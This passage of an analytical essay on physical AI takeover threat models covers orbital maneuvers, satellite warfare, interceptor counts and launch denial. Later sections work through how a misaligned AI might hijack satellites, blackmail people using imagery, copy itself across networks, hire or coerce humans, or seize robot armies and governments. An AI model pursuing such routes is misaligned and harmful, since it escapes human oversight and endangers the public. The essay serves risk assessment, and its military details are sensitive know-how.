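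The paths are predictable because a satellite's speed in a circular orbit depends only on its distance *r* from the centre of the Earth:

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{\mu}{r}}$$

Here *μ*, which measures the strength of the Earth's gravity, is about 398,600 km³/s². At a height of 500 km, a satellite travels at 7.6 km/s and completes a lap in 95 minutes. At geostationary height, 35,786 km up, it travels at 3.1 km/s and a lap takes a day. If a satellite fires its engine to go faster, it climbs into a larger orbit, takes longer to complete a lap and falls behind where it would have been, whereas an aircraft can speed up and stay at the same height.

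A satellite therefore catches up with one ahead of it by slowing down, which drops it into a lower and quicker orbit. Reesman and Wilson consider two satellites at 500 km on opposite sides of the Earth. Catching up this way takes at least 18 hours, because a satellite that dropped any lower would burn up in the atmosphere. The satellite could instead climb and let the target come round from behind, which can take as little as four hours. That path rises above 2,000 km, where the radiation belts begin to damage satellites built for low orbit. A path that stays below the belts would take about five and a half hours.

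### Changing height and direction

To climb from one circular orbit to another with little fuel, a satellite fires its engine once to enter an ellipse that touches both orbits, coasts along half of it, and fires again at the top. The trip takes half an orbital period of the ellipse:

$$t = \pi\sqrt{\frac{a^3}{\mu}}, \qquad a = \frac{r_1 + r_2}{2}$$

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the radii of the two orbits. From a height of 500 km to geostationary height, *r*₁ is 6,878 km and *r*₂ is 42,164 km, so *a* is 24,521 km and the trip takes 5.3 hours.

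Turning an orbit is quick but expensive. All the satellite's speed points along its present path, and the engine has to redirect it. Turning a circular orbit through an angle *i* without changing its height takes a change of speed of

$$\Delta v = 2v\sin\!\left(\frac{i}{2}\right)$$

Turning a satellite's orbital plane by 60 degrees takes a change in speed equal to the satellite's current speed. At 500 km that is 7.6 km/s, far beyond what most satellites can manage. The engine also has to fire where the old and new planes cross, so the satellite may have to wait up to half an orbit, which is under an hour in low orbit and 12 hours at geostationary height. In 2018 a rocket left a geostationary satellite in a plane 17 degrees from the intended one. Correcting the mistake used about 40% of the satellite's lifetime delta-v, the total change in speed its fuel allows.

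A patient operator can get some of this turn almost free. The Earth bulges at the equator, and the extra mass there slowly swings orbital planes around the Earth's axis. For a circular orbit of radius *r* tilted at an angle *i* to the equator, the rate is

$$\dot{\Omega} = -\frac{3}{2}\,J_2\left(\frac{R}{r}\right)^2\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{r^3}}\,\cos i$$

where *R* is the Earth's radius and *J*₂, about 0.00108, measures the bulge. At 550 km and a tilt of 53 degrees, typical for Starlinks, the plane swings about 4.5 degrees a day. At 350 km it swings nearly 5. A satellite that moves down 200 km therefore drifts away from its old plane by half a degree a day, and can climb back up when it reaches the plane it wants. SpaceX used this drift to spread early batches of 60 Starlinks over three planes. It doesn't change the tilt itself, so it can't take a satellite from an equatorial orbit to a polar one.

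| Move | Time | Change of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Climb from 500 km to geostationary height | 5.3 hours | 3.8 km/s |
| Turn a 500 km orbit by 30 degrees | Under an hour | 3.9 km/s |
| Turn a 500 km orbit by 60 degrees | Under an hour | 7.6 km/s |
| Swing a Starlink's plane 20 degrees around the Earth's axis with the engine | Under an hour | 2.1 km/s |
| Make the same swing by drifting 200 km lower | 6 weeks | 0.2 km/s |
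| Move halfway round the geostationary orbit | 1 week | 0.15 km/s |
| Move halfway round the geostationary orbit at leisure | 1 month | 0.03 km/s |

Most operators choose slow maneuvers that use little fuel, because a satellite that runs out can't hold its position or avoid collisions. Reesman and Wilson note that commercial satellites usually take up to several weeks to change position in geostationary orbit, so one that moved much faster would attract attention.

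### Electric propulsion

Electric engines use electricity to throw out small amounts of propellant at very high speed. In *Exotic Space Warfare* (Roberts, Staats and Melbourne, 2024), the orbit specialist Thomas Roberts compares a small chemical thruster, which would burn about 10,000 kg of propellant in a year of continuous use, with the electric engine on NASA's Dawn probe, which used about 85 kg. Dawn's engine pushed only about a tenth as hard, but for the same push it would still have used less than a tenth of the propellant.

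Electric engines produce very little thrust. A one-tonne satellite with a thrust of 0.3 newtons, about the weight of 30 grams, would need almost six months to spiral from low orbit to geostationary height. Roberts therefore rules out electric propulsion for moves that have to happen within hours. Starlink satellites also use electric thrusters, and typically need weeks after launch to climb to their working height before they add capacity to the network.

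### The Moon and Mars

Spacecraft with people on board have usually taken about three days to reach the Moon. The direct path that uses the least fuel takes about five days, and the Apollo missions took two days less by going only slightly faster. NASA's New Horizons probe crossed the Moon's orbit nine hours after launch in 2006, but it was on its way to Pluto and didn't have to slow down at the Moon.

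Mars is harder to reach quickly because both planets are moving around the Sun. A low-fuel trip takes seven to nine months, and the spacecraft has to leave when Mars will be in the right place at the end of it. That alignment returns after

$$S = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{T_E} - \dfrac{1}{T_M}}$$

where *T*<sub>E</sub> is the Earth's year of 365 days and *T*<sub>M</sub> is the Martian year of 687 days. The answer is 780 days, or about 26 months. A crew that just missed a window could therefore wait 26 months and then travel for another eight, a serious drawback for anyone counting on Mars as a refuge. More fuel makes the window wider and the trip shorter, but no ship now flying could leave at any time and arrive within weeks.

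### What fuel, engines and preparation can change

The 5.3-hour trip to geostationary height follows the path that needs the least fuel. A satellite that left low orbit at escape speed would get there in 2.2 hours, but it would have to brake much harder to stay there, and the total speed change would be 7.3 km/s instead of 3.8.

Saving time this way soon becomes impractical, because the engine also has to push the extra fuel. If the exhaust leaves at speed *u*, a spacecraft that starts with mass *m*₀ and ends with mass *m*₁ can change its speed by

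$$\Delta v = u\ln\!\left(\frac{m_0}{m_1}\right)$$

A chemical engine with a reasonable exhaust speed of 3 km/s burns 2.6 tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrives on the slow trip, and more than ten tonnes on the fast one.

*Physics Gets a Vote* (Reesman and Wilson, 2021) argues that spacecraft will never fly around like fighter jets. As an extreme case, it calculates that travelling in a straight line from 400 km to geostationary height in 30 seconds would take a speed change of 2,400 km/s. By the same simple arithmetic, making the trip in about half an hour would take 40 km/s. That is still nearly six times what a fully refuelled Starship could manage, so the paper's conclusion holds for any chemical rocket, though by a much smaller margin than the 2,400 km/s figure suggests.

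Refuelling in orbit would help, once SpaceX or someone else has mastered it. Reesman and Wilson calculate that a full Starship could change its speed by 6.9 km/s. From an orbit above the equator, that would barely be enough to reach the orbit of the International Space Station, which is tilted by 51 degrees. It would not be enough to reach the near-polar orbits that many Earth-observation satellites use. Only spacecraft in nearly the same plane as a fuel depot could reach it without using a lot of fuel.

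Better engines could ease some of these limits. Nuclear propulsion would produce more thrust than electric engines and use less propellant than chemical ones. Roberts notes that American rules make approval costly and forbid using nuclear propulsion in the most crowded orbits. A misaligned AI might ignore the rules, but it would still have to build and test the engine.

Launching a new satellite is often quicker than moving an existing one to a different orbital plane. The rocket can put the satellite straight into the right plane, and the Earth's rotation carries most launch sites under a suitable plane at least once a day. If the rocket and satellite are already built and ready, the wait for launch might therefore be less than a day, plus some hours for the satellite to reach a particular position in its orbit. Launching from an aircraft, as Pegasus does, can shorten the wait because the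 aircraft can fly to a better starting point.

Placing satellites in advance can save the most time. If an operator already has satellites in many orbital planes, one of them may pass over the right place within minutes, and none has to change plane, which takes a lot of fuel. In Roberts and colleagues, the main contributors disagree about how much these satellites should then move. Benjamin Staats, a US Army space officer, wants satellites that can keep manoeuvring to respond to surprises and hold good positions. Roberts thinks a few well-timed burns would bring most of the benefits, since even a small change of speed soon takes a satellite kilometres off its expected path. The launches needed to refuel constantly moving satellites could instead put more satellites in orbit. Roberts has the stronger case while refuelling remains unproven, though cheap Starship flights would weaken it.

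Preparation can also reduce how much warning others get. Reesman and Wilson describe how an operator could spend weeks moving a satellite into the same orbital plane as another, on a path that passes 100 km away and looks like a coincidence. A small burn could then close the distance. An observer who didn't treat the satellite as a threat until that burn would have hours at most to respond.

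## What a war in space shows about attack and recovery

Satellites are hard to defend because they follow predictable paths and have no cover. They are also hard to replace, and repair crews can rarely reach them. If physical delays favour the attacker anywhere, they should do so in orbit. But an attacker also needs rockets, launch pads and time to smash satellites, and only hacking them may leave the hardware intact.

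No country has fought a full war in space, so the evidence comes from weapons tests, a few real attacks and calculations. In September 2026 the United States admitted that it keeps space weapons in orbit. *The tragedy of the orbital commons* (Salter, 2026) quotes a Space Force statement that describes "kinetic and non-kinetic means", so the service can destroy satellites by hitting them and disrupt them in other ways, such as jamming.

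### How quickly each kind of attack works

Jamming drowns out a satellite's signal with radio noise. It takes effect as soon as the jammer starts transmitting and ends when the jammer stops. Hackers can act almost as fast once they are inside a network, though getting in may take months.

Russian military hackers attacked the American company Viasat's satellite network on 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They got in through a badly configured remote-access system at a control centre in Turin and sent commands that overwrote part of the memory in customers' modems. Within hours, tens of thousands of modems across Europe stopped working, including those that a German company used to monitor about 5,800 wind turbines. The satellite was unharmed and the turbines kept generating electricity. Viasat stabilised the network within days but had to ship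 roughly 30,000 new modems, so some customers waited weeks for a replacement.

Ukraine found a substitute before Viasat finished the repair. Starlink terminals began to arrive four days after the attack and worked almost immediately, because SpaceX already had about 2,000 satellites in orbit. When Russia jammed the terminals that spring, SpaceX changed its software within about a day to get around some of the jamming.

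Missiles are slower but do permanent damage. A missile launched from the ground can hit a satellite in low orbit in about ten minutes, but takes hours to reach geostationary orbit. The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed at least one of their own satellites with a missile.

A weapon already in orbit may need only hours to reach its target if it starts close by. If it starts in a different orbital plane and has little fuel, it may have to drift for weeks or months. The target's owner may see it approaching without being able to tell whether it will attack. In October 2026 a Russian satellite, Cosmos 2612, spent several days shadowing a radar-imaging satellite owned by the American arm of the Finnish company ICEYE, at times from a few kilometres away. *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor* (Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) reports that LeoLabs, the company that tracked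 the approach, found no proof of hostile intent.

Debris usually takes the longest to do its damage. Russia's 2021 missile test, at 485 km, scattered more than 1,500 trackable fragments and forced the space station's crew to shelter in their capsules for two hours. Fragments at that height mostly fall out of orbit within a few years. China's 2007 test was at 865 km, where the air is much thinner, and many of its thousands of fragments were still in orbit 17 years later, according to the Center for Space Policy and Strategy (2024).

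| Attack | Time to take effect | What restores the service | Time to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking or jamming | Seconds to hours | New software, new ground equipment or another network | Hours to weeks |
| Missile from the ground | Minutes in low orbit, hours at geostationary height | A spare in orbit or a new launch | Hours to weeks with a spare, days to years with a launch |
| Weapon already in orbit | Hours to months | A spare in orbit or a new launch | As for a missile |
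| Debris | Mostly years | Moving to a cleaner orbit or waiting for the fragments to fall | Months to decades |

The fastest attacks tend to be the easiest to undo. An important exception is when hackers take control of a satellite's thrusters, because they can use up its fuel or steer it into the atmosphere, and a software update can't reverse either.

### Losses against replacements

Suppose a country has *N*₀ working satellites, loses *a* of them a day and launches *b* replacements a day. After *t* days it has

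$$N(t) = N_0 - (a - b)\,t$$

A fleet of 10,000 satellites that loses 200 a day and replaces 20 a day shrinks by 180 a day. It has 4,600 left after 30 days and none after 56.

Destroying the launch sites on the first day makes little difference to that month. The fleet falls to 4,000 satellites instead of 4,600, because launches would have replaced only a tenth of the losses. The launch sites matter more for recovery. If the attacks stop on day 30, a country that can still launch 20 satellites a day needs another 270 days to get back to 10,000, and a country without launch sites has to rebuild them first.

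Spares in orbit help much sooner. If the country starts with 3,000 of them and has no launch sites, it can replace every loss for 15 days. The working fleet then shrinks by 200 a day and reaches 7,000 on day 30. The spares would help less if the attacker could find and destroy them too.

| Case (all numbers invented) | Working after 15 days | Working after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 launches a day | 7,300 | 4,600 |
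| No launch sites | 7,000 | 4,000 |
| No launch sites, but 3,000 spares in orbit | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| 20 launches a day, but the attacker has only 3,000 weapons | 7,300 | 7,600 |

In the last case, the attacker runs out of weapons on day 15 and the fleet starts to recover. Gilbert and colleagues expect a real war in space to depend on endurance too. They argue it would probably be a long contest of jamming, countermeasures and replacement launches, and that a side that fired most of its interceptors early would be exposed later. The United States reportedly used about a quarter of its most capable missile-defence interceptors in a 12-day conflict with Iran.

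The invented loss rate is probably far too high for missiles. Destroying 200 satellites a day for 30 days would take at least 6,000 missiles. Even if anti-satellite missiles were as easy to make as Patriot interceptors, building that many would take nearly ten years at Lockheed Martin's 2025 production rate for Patriots. The invented replacement rate of 20 satellites a day is also generous, at more than twice SpaceX's launch rate in the spring of 2026.

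A fleet can also lose half of its satellites and keep more than half of its usefulness. In September 2023, Starlink served about two million customers with fewer than 5,000 working satellites. It had more than 11,000 by October 2026, so it could lose thousands and still cover most of the world, though with slower connections.

Navigation satellites are much easier to knock out one by one because there are few of them. Russia's GLONASS system has 24 and China's BeiDou has 37. An attacker with 20 suitable missiles could ruin either system's accuracy, while the same 20 would destroy less than 0.2% of Starlink.

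Large numbers offer less protection against hacking. Thousands of satellites may run the same software and take orders from the same control centres, so one intrusion could disable most of them in an hour. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one event disables many supposedly independent units. If hackers disabled 9,000 satellites out of 10,000 and engineers recovered 8,000 of them within five hours, the attack would barely interrupt the service. But if the hackers used those five hours to send all 9,000 into the atmosphere, replacing them at 20 a day would take 15 months.

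Hackers could not bring down satellites like Starlinks in five hours, because the satellites' weak electric thrusters would need weeks to do it, so engineers might regain control in time. Hackers could do lasting damage sooner by overwriting the software a satellite needs to receive commands.

### Why interceptors have to be so numerous

An attacker could try to block replacements by shooting down rockets as they climb. It might do this with space-based interceptors, which are orbiting weapons meant to destroy missiles or rockets in flight. But a satellite in low orbit can't stay over a launch site. At 500 km it passes overhead in minutes, so a country that wants one interceptor always in range has to spread many of them around the Earth.

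If each interceptor can reach a distance *d* and they are evenly spread over a sphere of radius *r*, the share in range of any one point is roughly

$$f = \frac{\pi d^2}{4\pi r^2} = \left(\frac{d}{2r}\right)^2$$

At a height of 500 km, *r* is 6,878 km. With a reach of 1,000 km, *f* is about 1/190, so a country needs about 190 interceptors to have an average of one in range. Even then, if the interceptors were scattered at random, none would be in range 37% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 570 interceptors. Careful spacing would reduce the number needed, but destroying several rockets at once would multiply it.

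Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, applied similar geometry to Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in 2025. Their model gives the number of interceptors as

$$N = \frac{4R^2 \sin L}{\left(v\,(t_b - t_r) + p\right)^2}\; n$$

where *R* is the Earth's radius, *L* is the highest latitude the system has to cover, *v* is the interceptor's speed and *n* is the number of missiles launched together. The missile is vulnerable for a time *t*<sub>b</sub>, of which the defender spends *t*<sub>r</sub> detecting it and deciding to fire. The missiles start from within a radius *p*.

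Lair and colleagues think an interceptor speed of 4 km/s is the most feasible. Such an interceptor and the satellite that carries it would together weigh about 715 kg. The table uses that speed and a delay of 30 seconds before firing. The last column is the total weight divided by the 17.5 tonnes that a Falcon 9 can carry.

| Missiles to stop | Launched together | Time available from launch | Interceptors | Falcon 9 loads |
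|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-burning North Korean mobile missiles | 4 | 100 seconds | 5,646 | About 230 |
| Chinese missiles in silos | 110 | 190 seconds | 27,319 | About 1,120 |
| Russian Sarmat missiles in silos | 34 | 345 seconds | 2,646 | About 110 |

The North Korean missile is hypothetical, and Lair and colleagues chose it to show how much a short burn matters. The Russian case needs fewer interceptors partly because it allows interception until 100 seconds after the engines stop, by which point most of the warheads would have separated and escaped. Every case assumes one interceptor is enough for each missile, and sending two would double the fleet.

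Satellites at these heights last about five years, so the owner also has to replace a fifth of them every year. For the Chinese case, that means about 220 Falcon 9 launches a year, more than the 165 that SpaceX managed in 2025. At SpaceX's 2025 rate, the owner could never finish the fleet, because old interceptors would eventually fall out of orbit as fast as new ones arrived. Starship could change this if it flew often. With 100 tonnes per flight, it would need about 200 flights to build the fleet and 40 a year to maintain it.

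Several of the model's assumptions favour the defender. Interceptors reach full speed instantly and cost $1.3 million each, although the US Navy's most advanced comparable interceptor costs nearly $30 million. Even so, the Chinese case comes to about $118 billion at first and $24 billion a year afterwards. One of the paper's lower cost figures is probably a mistake, because the text puts a doubled version of the Russian system at about $4 billion, while the table gives $11.4 billion before doubling.

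Attackers can easily increase the number of interceptors a defender needs, because that number is inversely proportional to the square of the time available to intercept a missile. If China's missiles burned for 100 seconds instead of 190, the defender would need about 130,000 interceptors instead of 27,000, according to the same model. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a 100-second missile would need to be only about 5% heavier.

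*Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies* (Priedhorsky and Wells, 2026) examines how a defender could save time by firing sooner. In the North Korean case, cutting the delay from 30 seconds to zero would roughly halve the number of interceptors needed, from 5,646 to about 2,770. But the defender would then have to fire before knowing what it was shooting at, and could waste interceptors on harmless rockets.

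Small interceptors don't solve the problem, according to the physicist David Wright. In 2025 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton proposed "Brilliant Swarms", a system of up to 2,000 satellites weighing 40 to 80 kg each. Wright's 2026 analysis, summarised in DefenseHub's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Missile Defense Has a Physics Problem*, found that the part that hits the missile would weigh about 95 kg with its fuel, not counting the rocket that sends it there. If the 2,000 satellites were in groups of five, each group would have to cover a distance of 950 km. A satellite that could do that and catch a missile just after its engines stopped would weigh 10,900 kg. No interceptor within Wright's limit on acceleration could catch a missile while its engines were still burning.

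Spacing the satellites evenly reduces each one's weight to 2,490 kg and makes it possible to hit missiles while their engines are burning. But launching 2,000 of them would still take about 285 Falcon 9 launches, compared with about nine for the same number of 80 kg satellites. Wright also calculated that 240 kg satellites would leave more than three-quarters of the sky at middle latitudes uncovered. The gaps would be predictable, so an opponent could wait for one.

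Rockets carrying satellites are easier targets than nuclear missiles because they burn for longer, typically eight or nine minutes, and launch from a few known sites. Putting 500 seconds into the formula, with the same speed and delay, gives only about 40 interceptors for each rocket in a simultaneous launch. A real system would need more, to allow for misses and surprise launches. Still, a fleet far too small to stop a nuclear attack could stop a country from replacing its satellites.

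### Whether a leader could lock rivals out

Once Starship is in regular service, SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, according to Forethought's November 2026 podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)*. The episode discusses whether the United States could use this lead to keep rivals out of space. Parrack expects the country to build the means to do this but refrain from using them.

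*Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) gives the fuller argument. Every rival has to launch from Earth before it can build anything in orbit or on the Moon. A leader that placed interceptors first could destroy its rivals' rockets and keep space to itself. Some orbits offer five to seven times as much usable solar energy per square metre as the ground, and industry could keep growing in space after it reaches its limits on Earth. If the leader's space industry kept doubling while its rivals had none, the leader could eventually outgrow them all.

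Stone and colleagues estimate that interceptors covering today's fixed launch sites would cost $150 billion to $390 billion to set up, and $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion over 20 years. The 20-year estimate for Golden Dome is similar, at about $1.2 trillion. Peaceful methods would hinder a rival much less. Taking the best orbits and lunar sites first might add $49 billion to $73 billion to the rival's costs, or 5 to 7% of a trillion-dollar programme.

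Stone and colleagues mention that rivals could respond by launching many rockets in quick succession, attacking the interceptors or threatening war on Earth. The podcast adds jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. Most of these would take much less time than replacing the interceptors. The leader would need years to deploy its fleet, but a hacker might disable it in hours, and missiles could wreck the fleet's launch sites in less than an hour.

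Lair and colleagues note that by 2019 Russia had deployed lasers that can dazzle satellites alongside at least five of its mobile missile divisions. They also describe cheap decoys that a highly automated defence might use up its interceptors on, such as research rockets with boosters that look like a missile's to an infrared sensor. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that small ground-launched weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to one over undefended interceptors, though the anti-satellite missiles that countries have actually built are probably much more expensive.

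Stone and colleagues estimate about a 5% chance that a lead in space gives its owner decisive control, about an 85% chance that it gives a large advantage that a well-resourced rival could still reverse, and a 10% chance that it makes little difference to the existing balance of power. These are judgements rather than model outputs, but the low figure for decisive control makes sense. The leader has to keep the interceptors working against improving countermeasures and protect its supplies on Earth while its industry in space goes through several doublings, which would take years even if each were quick.

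Debris is an even weaker way to stop launches, because a rocket passes through the crowded orbits in minutes while satellites stay there for years. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) estimates that each square metre of a spacecraft in low orbit suffers about 10⁻¹¹ mission-ending hits a second. For a rocket with an area of 100 square metres that spends 500 seconds there, the expected number of hits is

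$$10^{-11} \times 100 \times 500 = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about one for every two million launches. Even if a chain of collisions made the danger 500,000 times worse, about 78% of rockets would get through. A satellite of one square metre would suffer a fatal hit about every two days in the same conditions.

An attacker could launch fine pellets on purpose. Assuming every hit is fatal, Forethought's formula implies that the attacker would need about 6,000 tonnes of millimetre-wide pellets to hit each rocket once on average. Delivering them would take about 340 Falcon 9 launches, and the attacker would have to keep replacing them as they fell out of orbit. Rockets could also carry shields. A misaligned AI could therefore use debris to destroy everyone's satellites, including its own, but not to shut people out of space for long.

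### An AI that controls only satellites

A misaligned AI might avoid construction delays by hijacking satellites that are already in orbit. Suppose it controls several hundred commercial satellites, or even a few thousand, but has no robots, factories, launch sites or human helpers. Hacking that many is plausible, since a single badly protected ground station can give access to a whole network. Military satellites would be much harder to hack.

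The AI could disrupt satellite services quickly and easily. It could interrupt satellite internet, put false reports on satellite television and interfere with the weak signals of GPS, which phone networks and stock exchanges use to keep time. False GPS signals already affected about 1,500 flights a day in 2024, mostly as a side effect of wars. But less than 5% of the world's communications travel by satellite. Ships, aircraft and Pacific islands with few undersea cables would suffer far more than London or Shanghai.

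The AI might achieve more by staying hidden. With 500 imaging satellites, it could photograph most places on Earth several times a day, clouds permitting. It could watch ports and crops to predict market prices, find secret military sites, or notice an official's unexplained yacht. It couldn't identify faces from the pictures, but they could help it earn money or blackmail people. It would still need those people to do whatever it couldn't do itself on the ground.

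Open threats would start a contest that the AI would probably lose. Once it grounded flights or blacked out a region, engineers could trace the affected satellites to their control centres, disconnect them and repair the weakness the AI had used. If the AI had locked the engineers out of a satellite, governments could jam it or, in low orbit, shoot it down. In the loss and replacement model, the AI's replacement rate is zero. If it started with 1,000 satellites and people recovered or disabled a tenth of those it still controlled each day, it would have about 480 left after a week and 42 after a month.

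Meanwhile, people on the ground would switch to backups. The usual estimate is that losing GPS would cost the United States $1 billion a day. That figure is an average over a 30-day outage, from a 2019 study by the research institute RTI International for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). RTI thought the cost could be 50% higher during the planting season, because so many farmers steer their machinery by GPS.

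A billion dollars was less than 2% of America's daily output at the time. A British estimate from 2023 was much higher as a share of output, putting the cost of a week without satellite navigation at £7.6 billion, or roughly 15% of what Britain produces in a week. The gap suggests that the result depends heavily on what researchers count. Neither study covered an intelligent attacker that also went after the backups. Even the British figure describes a severe recession in which society could still act.

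Backup clocks give engineers time to respond, though how much depends on the clock. According to NIST, a good rubidium clock that loses its GPS signal stays accurate to a microsecond for about 73 hours, while a caesium clock, which drifts 1.2 nanoseconds a day, stays within 0.3 microseconds for about eight months. Many mobile networks need their masts synchronised to within one to three microseconds, so a caesium clock could keep them synchronised through a long outage.

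Many masts have cheaper clocks that may drift too far within a day, and nobody has a complete list of which masts have which clocks. Phone service could therefore get worse for several days before engineers restored it by sending accurate time through cables or installing better clocks. Aviation can fall back on older radio beacons, and the United States has kept enough of them for an aircraft anywhere over its mainland to find an airport within 100 nautical miles where it can land without GPS.

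An AI that controlled only satellites could therefore cause widespread disruption, exert some coercion and perhaps briefly control a few places that depend heavily on satellites. It would not gain decisive control, because people could repair what it attacked, while it could not replace the satellites it lost.

### What carries over to Earth

Having reserves ready at the start is an advantage in any short war. A month-long takeover would end before a new drone factory or transformer plant opened. Defenders would have to rely on what was already in their warehouses, as Ukraine relied on satellites that SpaceX had launched before the invasion.

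Shared software is a danger for machines on the ground as well as for satellites. A single bad update could stop ten thousand delivery robots or solar inverters, even if they are spread across many cities and could otherwise substitute for one another. They may be easier to recover than a satellite, since a technician can reach a machine on the ground and replace its control board. That helps only if the technician has spare boards that the attacker hasn't also compromised.

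The interceptor calculations apply poorly to attacks on Earth. A country needs about 190 interceptors in orbit to keep one in range of a launch site, because each interceptor keeps moving along its orbit and is out of range most of the time. On Earth, an armed drone can wait on a roof beside a power station for weeks, so an attacker needs far fewer weapons for each target. Defenders also benefit, because people and vehicles can hide in forests, tunnels and cities in ways that a satellite can't.

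The hijacked satellites lose their value over time only because the AI controls nothing on the ground. If it also controlled the soldiers or robots guarding the control centres, engineers could not walk in and disconnect them. If it controlled a launch company, it could replace satellites while its opponents could not.

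## Takeover with machines and people already in place

An AI could try to hijack satellites and also take control of computers, robots, soldiers and officials on the ground, all without building anything.

### Computer systems and the machines they run

An AI might need only a few hours to copy itself to other computers. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. But those computers have to be powerful enough to run the AI, which for a large one means a data centre with specialised chips.

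Once inside other networks, the AI could also use the machines connected to them. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that an enemy may need only a software update to take control of millions of robots, drones and driverless vehicles. In one of their examples, hijacked vehicles and drones attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach and disrupt a third of American container shipping. The machines would need hours at most to get there. But hijacked machines would be much better at disrupting infrastructure than at keeping it running, since a lorry that can block a motorway can't repair a power line.

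*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a 2025 RAND Corporation exercise in which participants played senior American officials. The players first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it and had spread through computer networks around the world. The agents also controlled robots, drones and parts of the water and power supply. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. However, RAND had decided in advance how far the agents would spread, so the exercise is not evidence that a real AI could get that far in a week.

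The slowest physical step on this route is repairing hardware that breaks or reconnecting a cable that someone pulls out. Software can't do this alone, so an AI might seize computers within hours but still need people or capable robots on site to keep control of them.

### Hired, deceived and frightened people

An AI with money could hire people online, and many would never know who employed them. A technician can fly almost anywhere in a day or two, so travel is the slowest physical step for small jobs.

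Raising an armed force takes longer, though perhaps less than one might expect. The Russian mercenary company Wagner recruited about 40,000 prisoners in the second half of 2022 and gave many of them only a few weeks of training. In June 2023 its fighters mutinied, occupied a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and came within about 200 km of Moscow in a day, before their leader called them off. Wagner grew so fast because the Russian state opened its prisons and supplied weapons. An AI recruiting in secret would have no such help, and any recruit might report it.

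An AI could control far more people with threats than with wages. The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), points out that the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. That percentage understates the force the surrender required. About 2,000 Dutch soldiers also died in the five-day campaign, and Germany's threat to bomb Utrecht was credible only because it had spent years building an army and an air force. An AI could make such a threat within minutes of gaining control of the right weapons, but those weapons would have to exist already.

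### Capturing a government or an army

Coup plotters use forces the state has already assembled. Their units are often in barracks near the capital, so the slowest physical step is moving them to the presidential palace, military headquarters and broadcasters.

| Coup | Seizing the capital | Securing the country |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1936 | Failed in Madrid within days | Nearly three years of civil war |
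| Chile, 1973 | Less than a day | Weeks to crush open resistance |
| Portugal, 1974 | Less than a day | Two years, including two failed counter-coups |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Failed after three days | Never |
| Myanmar, 2021 | Hours | Still fighting a civil war four years later |
| Niger, 2023 | Hours | The army's leaders gave their support the next day |

About half of all coup attempts since 1950 have failed. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that whether a coup succeeds depends mainly on what officers expect one another to do. Few officers want to fight their own army, so officers join the side that looks likely to win. In Moscow in 1991, commanders hesitated to attack the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed.

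AI could make this human cooperation unnecessary, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey only the leader, leaving no soldiers to refuse an illegal order. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into its systems, and those systems might pass it on to any AI they help build. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons faster than its opponents.

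A misaligned AI would be in much the same position as one with a secret loyalty, except that it would serve its own goals. Human plotters might give it the opportunity to take control. In the LessWrong discussion of Forethought's paper, a commenter argued that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it to do so and can't easily use people to keep it under control at the same time.

A robot army could change sides as soon as its software changed, with no officers to win over. This would cut the seizure to minutes and might shorten the years of consolidation too, since robots don't desert. An AI could do this only in a country that had already automated much of its army, and other countries could still respond. After the coup in Niger, neighbouring states threatened to use force unless the president was back in office within a week, but never sent troops. Nuclear-armed states might act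 differently if an AI had seized one of their rivals.

### Things that spread by themselves

Software can spread with almost no physical delay. In January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer infected about 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. Unlike a large AI, it was only a few hundred bytes long and could run on any of those computers.

A disease can spread only as fast as people meet and become infectious. Researchers reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and it had reached about 170 countries two months later, which is very fast for a disease. To release one, an AI would first need a laboratory and people or robots to work in it, so the delays of physical testing would apply too.

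Spreading a computer worm or a disease would not by itself give an AI control. A destructive worm would break computers that the AI might need, and a deadly disease would kill the people who kept its electricity on.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in his blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems could overpower humanity if there were enough of them, even if none were more capable than a person.

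Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so a company that has just trained one can run a huge number of copies on the same computers. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. Running the copies for a year, which is about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, the company could support

$$N = \frac{10^{30}}{10^{14} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}} \approx 3 \times 10^{8}$$

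or about 300 million copies. That is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the computers they had.

The result depends heavily on the amount of computation assumed for training. If training took 10²⁸ operations instead, the company could run only 3 million copies. These tireless experts would still be a formidable workforce, but they would need more time to match the rest of the world's resources.

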